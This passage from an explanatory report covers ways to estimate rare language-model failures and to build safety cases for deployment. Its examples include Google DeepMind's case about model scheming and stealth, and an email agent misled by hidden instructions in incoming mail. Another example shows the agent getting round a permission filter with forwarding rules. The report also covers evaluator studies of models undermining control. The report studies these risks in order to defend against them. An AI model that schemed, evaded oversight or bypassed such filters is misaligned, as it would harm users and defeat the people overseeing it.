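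2. Make small random changes to the kept cases to generate 900 new ones. An acceptance rule favours changes towards common values by exactly the amount needed to preserve the original distribution.
3. Run each new case. If it falls below the threshold, discard it and count the case it came from again.
4. Keep the most severe tenth of the new set, which gives a higher threshold, and repeat.

About a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, and about a tenth of those pass the second. After six stages the probability is

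$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. The six stages take $1{,}000 + 5 \times 900 = 5{,}500$ runs. A million plain runs would produce one failure on average.

If the cases in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 18 million runs to match that accuracy. The real error is larger because many cases descend from the same parents.

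The method depends on severity rising as cases get closer to failure. If an agent behaves perfectly until a message contains a secret phrase, every case without the phrase gets the same score, so keeping the "worst" tenth brings the search no closer to the failure. A stage can also discard cases that look mild but would have led to a failure in later stages. With an email agent, deleting the wrong message is a yes-or-no event, so the tester has to invent a score for how close the agent came to doing it.

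### RareTrap

Applying these methods to a language model also requires a probability distribution over prompts and a way to change a prompt slightly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that provides both. RareTrap generates each prompt from 200 random numbers $z$, drawn independently from a normal distribution.

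The conversion uses a second language model, the surrogate, whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) the tester can read. The prompt has 40 positions. For position $\ell$, RareTrap calculates the point

$$e_\ell = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell z.$$

Here $R_\ell$ rotates the 200 numbers differently for each position, $Q$ places them in the larger space of embeddings, and $\mu$ and $C^{1/2}$ match the result to the centre and spread of the surrogate's tokens. RareTrap picks the token nearest to each resulting point, joins the 40 tokens into text and sends it to the model under test. The rotations and $Q$ are random but stay fixed, so the same 200 numbers always give the same prompt. Subset simulation makes its small changes to these numbers. The probe is black-box because the tester needs only the replies of the model under test.

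Eshra and colleagues looked for runaway output, defined as a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. In the open-weight models they also looked for replies that repeat themselves almost completely. Each test began with 200 prompts. If at least 20 triggered the behaviour, they reported the share that did and stopped. Otherwise they extended the set to 1,000 and began subset simulation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed four levels. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimate implies that 335 of the last 1,000 cases reached 20,000:

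$$0.1^3 \times \frac{335}{1{,}000} = 0.000335.$$

This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one such reply.

The table gives the estimated probability of runaway output. The last column uses the tested model as its own surrogate, except for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, where the surrogate is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model | Surrogate Qwen3-0.6B | Other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
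| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | not tested |

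These figures do not estimate the share of users who will see a runaway reply. The conversion does not require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and people seldom type such strings. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Changing the surrogate changes the set of prompts, which is why the figure for Nemotron-Nano-9B goes from under 1% to over half. Comparisons between models are meaningful only within the first column, where all face the same distribution.

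Even there, the two commercial models ran under different conditions. GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort and Sonnet at "high". In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet, so the estimate for Sonnet describes the model and the filter together.

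Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against plain sampling, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. They also warn that ties can bias the result, which happen when different numbers produce the same prompt or different prompts produce replies of equal length.

### Forecasting from near misses

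A tester can also estimate the risk of failures that never occur in the tests by measuring how close each query comes to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query produces the behaviour when the model samples its answer. A query that looks safe after one answer may still produce a harmful answer once in every 10,000 samples.

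Their forecast extrapolates the most dangerous queries in a small test set to a larger number of queries. It has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in $n$ will exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

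Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the relationship in step 2 to be linear. The far tail of many distributions approaches one of a few standard shapes, and the relationship is linear for one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, or $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

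| Number of queries | Expected probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Queries that are each very unlikely to cause harm can together pose a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst single query.

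In their main test, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

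The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

Most of these experiments used the probability the model assigned to one fixed answer, which requires access to token probabilities and so is not black-box. Jones and colleagues also tried a black-box version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimating elicitation probabilities by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the method required at least a million answers.

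All the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. Their largest "deployment" had only 100,000 distinct queries, far fewer than a popular service receives in a day.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The behaviour to forecast was beginning a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

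In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of another 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error. They also fitted the line to the 50 highest scores instead of the original method's ten, so the example does not repeat that method exactly.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. First, the line depends on a few extreme scores, so chance affects it. Second, the tail may be curved. Third, a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test set. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million will probably contain none. Ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred, and a line fitted to the other scores cannot predict how the model will respond to them.

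The third cause may explain why the method did better in the original study. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so these queries probably resembled one another more than real users' prompts do. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3, but it changes the model and requires access to its weights.

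*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports good results on a related forecast, which used estimates for 30% of a set of harmful queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This test was easier because the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, and the random split put versions of the same query on both sides.

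### Estimators that need the model's internals

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling for their estimates, with a less safe copy of the model as the proposal. They make the copy by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answer. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a commercial model.

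Their results also matter for black-box testing, because rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. A tester who precisely measures the probability for a single wording may therefore still know little about how the model handles the same request worded differently.

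Angell and colleagues also ran a black-box test in which they repeated 313 harmful queries 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its single most likely answer. With 10,000 answers per query, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless. But the judge in this test flagged only 17.9% of queries for OLMo-3-7B, which suggests that it wrongly flags fewer than one answer in 10,000.

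*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a close relative of subset simulation to a model's activations instead of its prompts. In tiny models with one, two or four layers, it estimates the chance that a particular token will be the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Activations vary continuously, so the method can move towards the rare event in small steps. Earlier methods that searched through prompts often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated their probability as zero even though these tokens do occur.

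### When a search finds nothing

The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. If the search gets stuck, 3,000 steps may be 3,000 versions of the same test. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also vary the wrong part of the input, or stop at a case that is the worst only among similar cases.

The tester can still use any randomly drawn runs to bound a failure's probability. If none of RareTrap's first 1,000 prompts triggers a behaviour, the rule of three puts its probability below 0.3% on that distribution, whatever the later stages find. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs with the rule of three, but about 1.8 million with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound given by Corso and colleagues.

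For the rest of the search, a tester can use planted faults, as when checking a judge. Suppose that developers plant a certain kind of fault in copies of a system, and the search finds it in 90% of them. If they thought there was an even chance that the real system had such a fault, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

This is the probability that the fault exists, not that the system fails in use. It applies only to faults as easy to find as the planted ones.

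A failed search can also show that a repair made failures harder to find. For example, a search might find, within 200 attempts, a way to make an email agent delete the wrong message. If ten searches of 2,000 attempts each find none after an update, an attacker using the same method will probably need more effort than before, though an attacker using a different method may not.

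## How the evidence fits into a case for deployment

Someone deciding whether to release a system may have results from several kinds of test, each with its own assumptions. A safety case combines these results into an argument about one use of the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aviation, automotive and healthcare industries adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

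### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the agent deletes the wrong message in fewer than one task in 1,000". *Evidence* is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why last month's requests are a fair sample of next month's.

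A *defeater* is a doubt that, if correct, would undermine the claim. One defeater for the deletion claim is that the sampled requests were unusually easy. In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases, the developer has to look for defeaters and answer them. If a doubt remains, someone has to assess the risk it leaves and accept it openly.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

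1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The evidence for the second premise is the model's weak performance on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

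### Criticisms of current practice

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this case and could not tell exactly what it covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or stated whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also had no expiry date, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

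The reviewers also disputed the first premise. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to get past it. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

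They rated the test results as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tests of stealth, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the necessary stealth once deployed. They also argued that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't provide enough assurance on their own when a mistake could be this serious.

Google DeepMind had clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. In its original case, it had already listed several defeaters and maintained that the conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written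 it as research. If it was written as research, some of their demands were too strict.

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI developers start their safety cases too late. To show that an engine is safe, aircraft makers rely on records of how they identified hazards and changed the design to reduce them, as well as on successful test flights. An AI developer who starts writing the safety case shortly before release can report what the tests found, but little about choices made in training.

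A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to supply such records. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the supplier may also update the model outside the company's control, so the system in use may no longer be the one the company tested.

### A worked case for an email agent

Suppose a company wants to give 200 employees an email agent built on another developer's model. Each employee will assign it 20 tasks a day, for a total of 4,000. The agent fails if it deletes a message or discloses information against the user's wishes. The numbers in this example are invented.

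The main claim is that this version of the agent, with specified permissions, is acceptably safe to use on these employees' ordinary email over the next three months. Five narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | What no probe supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In expected use, fewer than 1 task in 1,000 ends in failure | Replays of recorded requests | The records omit some kinds of request | The failure rate that the company should accept |
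| Under every combination of known dangerous factors, fewer than 1 task in 100 ends in failure | Repeated runs of each combination | An untested wording makes failure much more likely | Proof that the list of dangers is complete |
| The agent cannot delete permanently, or send messages outside the company without approval | A full sweep of the permission filter | The agent can reach the same result by another route | Assurance that employees read what they approve |
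| The company will notice failures in time to limit the harm | Known failures planted among the records | Real failures look different from the planted ones | Knowledge of failures that nobody notices |
| The company will withdraw the agent if it passes stated limits | Timed practice withdrawals | The harm is complete before the withdrawal | Willingness to follow the rule |

**Expected use.** The company replays 10,000 recorded requests in a simulated mailbox and finds no failures. It also plants 29 known failures among the results, and its judge catches all of them. If the judge caught less than 90% of such failures, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. Using 90% as the catch rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

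$$\frac{3}{10{,}000 \times 0.9} \approx 0.033\%,$$

or one failure in 3,000 tasks. The two results each have 95% confidence, so the company can have at least 90% confidence in both together.

The bound seems well below 1 in 1,000, but it covers only the kinds of request in the records. If the agent might fail on every other kind, the claim holds only if the other kinds make up less than about one in 1,500 tasks in real use. The employees have never used an agent, so their old emails don't show what they will ask it to do. Another 10,000 replays would do little to justify the assumption that other kinds of request are this rare, so the company would need different evidence, perhaps from a small trial.

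Even the lower rate of one in 3,000 would allow about 1.3 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. Most mistaken deletions are a nuisance if deleted messages stay in a recovery folder for 30 days. But if deleted messages disappear at once, the company might need a rate hundreds of times lower, and 10,000 runs would be too few to demonstrate it.

**Known dangers.** Sensitivity analysis and counterfactual tests help the company choose which factors to test separately. Suppose it chooses four: a hidden instruction in an incoming message, a long conversation since the user last stated a limit, an urgent deadline, and a goal that the agent can reach only by deleting something. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all of them at once, the company needs 574 runs of each combination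 without a failure, or 9,184 in total. This assumes that the judge catches every failure.

A 1% limit would still give poor protection from an attacker. If each message with hidden instructions worked 1% of the time, an attacker who sent 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A search for rare failures might find wordings that work more often, but it cannot show that none exist. The company therefore needs restrictions that hold even when the agent does the wrong thing.

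**Limits on permissions.** A filter outside the model can check each tool call before it takes effect. It needs to read only the tool, whether the recipient is inside the company and whether the user has approved the action. With EmailBench's 46 tools, that makes

$$46 \times 2 \times 2 = 184$$

combinations. The filter is deterministic, so the company can test each combination once. It can't sweep everything the agent might read, but it can sweep the small controller that decides what the agent is allowed to do.

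The sweep doesn't show that the three inputs are enough. EmailBench also includes tools for filters and settings, and an agent with similar tools might create a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address, disclosing messages without calling the tool that sends them. The company can block new forwarding rules, but only if it thinks of this route. A configuration error could also disable the filter, much as an error left Anthropic's security exercises connected to the internet.

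Approval adds protection only if people pay attention. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's case named alert fatigue and excessive trust in automation among the weaknesses of human oversight. If 5% of tasks need approval, each employee gets about one request a day. If half do, each gets ten and may start approving them without reading.

**Monitoring in use.** The first two claims depend on conditions staying much as they were in the tests, and monitoring provides evidence about whether they have. The company can measure how many planted failures its monitoring catches and how quickly, but this gives it little information about unfamiliar kinds of failure. Complaints and random checks of ordinary tasks can reveal some failures that the automated monitoring misses.

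The company should set the conditions for withdrawal before release, when it has less to lose by being strict. It might stop the agent after any disclosure outside the company, after an update to the model, and at the end of the three months unless someone renews the case. It could also set a daily limit on recoverable deletions. At a rate of one in 3,000, a limit of six a day would cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the rate rose tenfold, the agent would reach the limit on 99% of days. If the rate only doubled, the agent would take about 18 working days on average to reach the limit, so the company would also need a weekly or monthly limit. These figures assume that the monitoring catches every failure and that failures are independent.

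Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a similar decision for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They raise three timing problems for the claim that the company could take the agent down: the response comes some time after detection, the agent's abilities may grow while the claim is still in force, and faulty code may already be in robots that customers are using. The email company also has the third problem, because it can switch off the agent but cannot take back a message that an outsider has read.

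Barrett and colleagues also found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could build into their own safety cases. Developers do not currently supply one. The email company would have to rely on published test results, from which it may learn little about how the model behaves with this mailbox and these tools.

### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a system can have a good overall record and still be unsafe in one setting. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to those figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

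On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

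According to Waymo, none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count as injury crashes. But a car that drives among road workers endangers them even if it hits nobody. The incidents also happened after the period covered by the crash figures.

Even if such incidents did cause injuries, an average over all driving could hide them. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, and that human drivers have the same injury rate everywhere. Suppose also that a driverless car has ten times the human rate in closed lanes and 82% less than the human rate elsewhere. Its overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is

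$$0.9999 \times 0.18 + 0.0001 \times 10 \approx 0.181.$$

The cars still have about 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but to judge the danger to road workers, a regulator needs to know how often the cars enter a closure when they meet one. Eleven entries would be a rate of 1% if the cars had met 1,100 closures and 10% if they had met 110, and the number of miles driven does not show which rate is closer to the true one.

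An average also hides differences between cities. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco.

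After incidents in closed freeway lanes, Waymo removed freeways from its operating conditions. Its cars no longer encounter freeway closures while driving passengers, so Waymo does not have to prove that they can handle them. The rest of the service can continue on evidence from streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway driving had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on streets.

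The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The restriction does not solve this problem, because police can direct traffic on any street. Both recalls covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet.

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, keeping them off freeways raises the risk for passengers who switch to human drivers, while lowering it for road workers. Testing can't settle how to weigh these risks against each other, so someone has to decide.

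Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, made changes, and begun to bring the rides back in late July. In June it also recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. California's regulator said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. In a safety case, the autumn incidents would defeat the claim that the repair had worked.

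Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it has to satisfy regulators before driverless rides can return in California. A count of closures that the cars handled without the specialist stepping in would be useful evidence. Three hundred in a row would support an entry rate below 1%, if they were a fair sample of the closures in normal service. A major software change would restart the count. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a similar point about the injury record when he told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing.

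### Does a structured case improve judgement?

Supporters of safety cases argue that writing one exposes gaps that a list of test results would not. The email example partly supports this. When the company has to state what would defeat its claim about permissions, it has a reason to look for forwarding rules. When it has to justify its failure rate, it finds that an unmeasured share of new requests matters more than thousands of replays. Barrett and colleagues report that their fictional company revised its system, its deployment decision and the safety case while working through the argument.

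An explicit argument is also easier to criticize. The outside reviewers could cite the CrowdStrike accident against Google DeepMind's first premise because the company had written that premise down. If it had published only the test scores, readers would have had to guess how it got from the scores to a conclusion about harm.

Critics worry that the same structure can make weak evidence look complete. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They discuss one critic who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence throughout development. This defends the method as they would practise it, but the objection still applies to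 a case that a developer puts together just before release.

AI makes the problem worse, because a language model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and state what they do not understand. The researchers designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

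The email case could mislead a reader in this way. Its table gives the five claims equal space, although a sweep of 184 combinations can settle a question about the filter, while no probe can establish that the company will obey its own withdrawal rule. The calculation for expected use gives a precise figure of 0.033%, but it relies on an assumption about future requests. If that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be many times higher.

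A reviewer can counter this by writing an argument for the opposite conclusion, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did three times. It helps if the reviewer has nothing to gain from the release. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can find faults in its reasoning but can't check whether the developer left out unfavourable results.

### Access for outside evaluators

Developers have reasons to keep some of their evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants outside evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that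 Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In an earlier review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR used a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. An outsider with only the published report would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

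METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to describe how far its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, and roughly where, but they still have to take the reasoning that depends on it on trust.

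Access during development also lets evaluators study more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the last version before release comes too late for some of the most serious risks, because a developer may use a model internally long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and outside testers can't learn this just by querying the model. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though Apollo Research does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion.

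OpenAI has agreed to a first round of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, sets out rules on scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research explains that six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

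According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A safety case needs this kind of evidence as much as it needs the test results, because a perfect score on a deception test supports very little if the test misses most deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access equivalent to an employee's, but the arrangement falls short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

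Developers also still largely decide who gets access. In September 2026, a month before METR's staff moved in, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.
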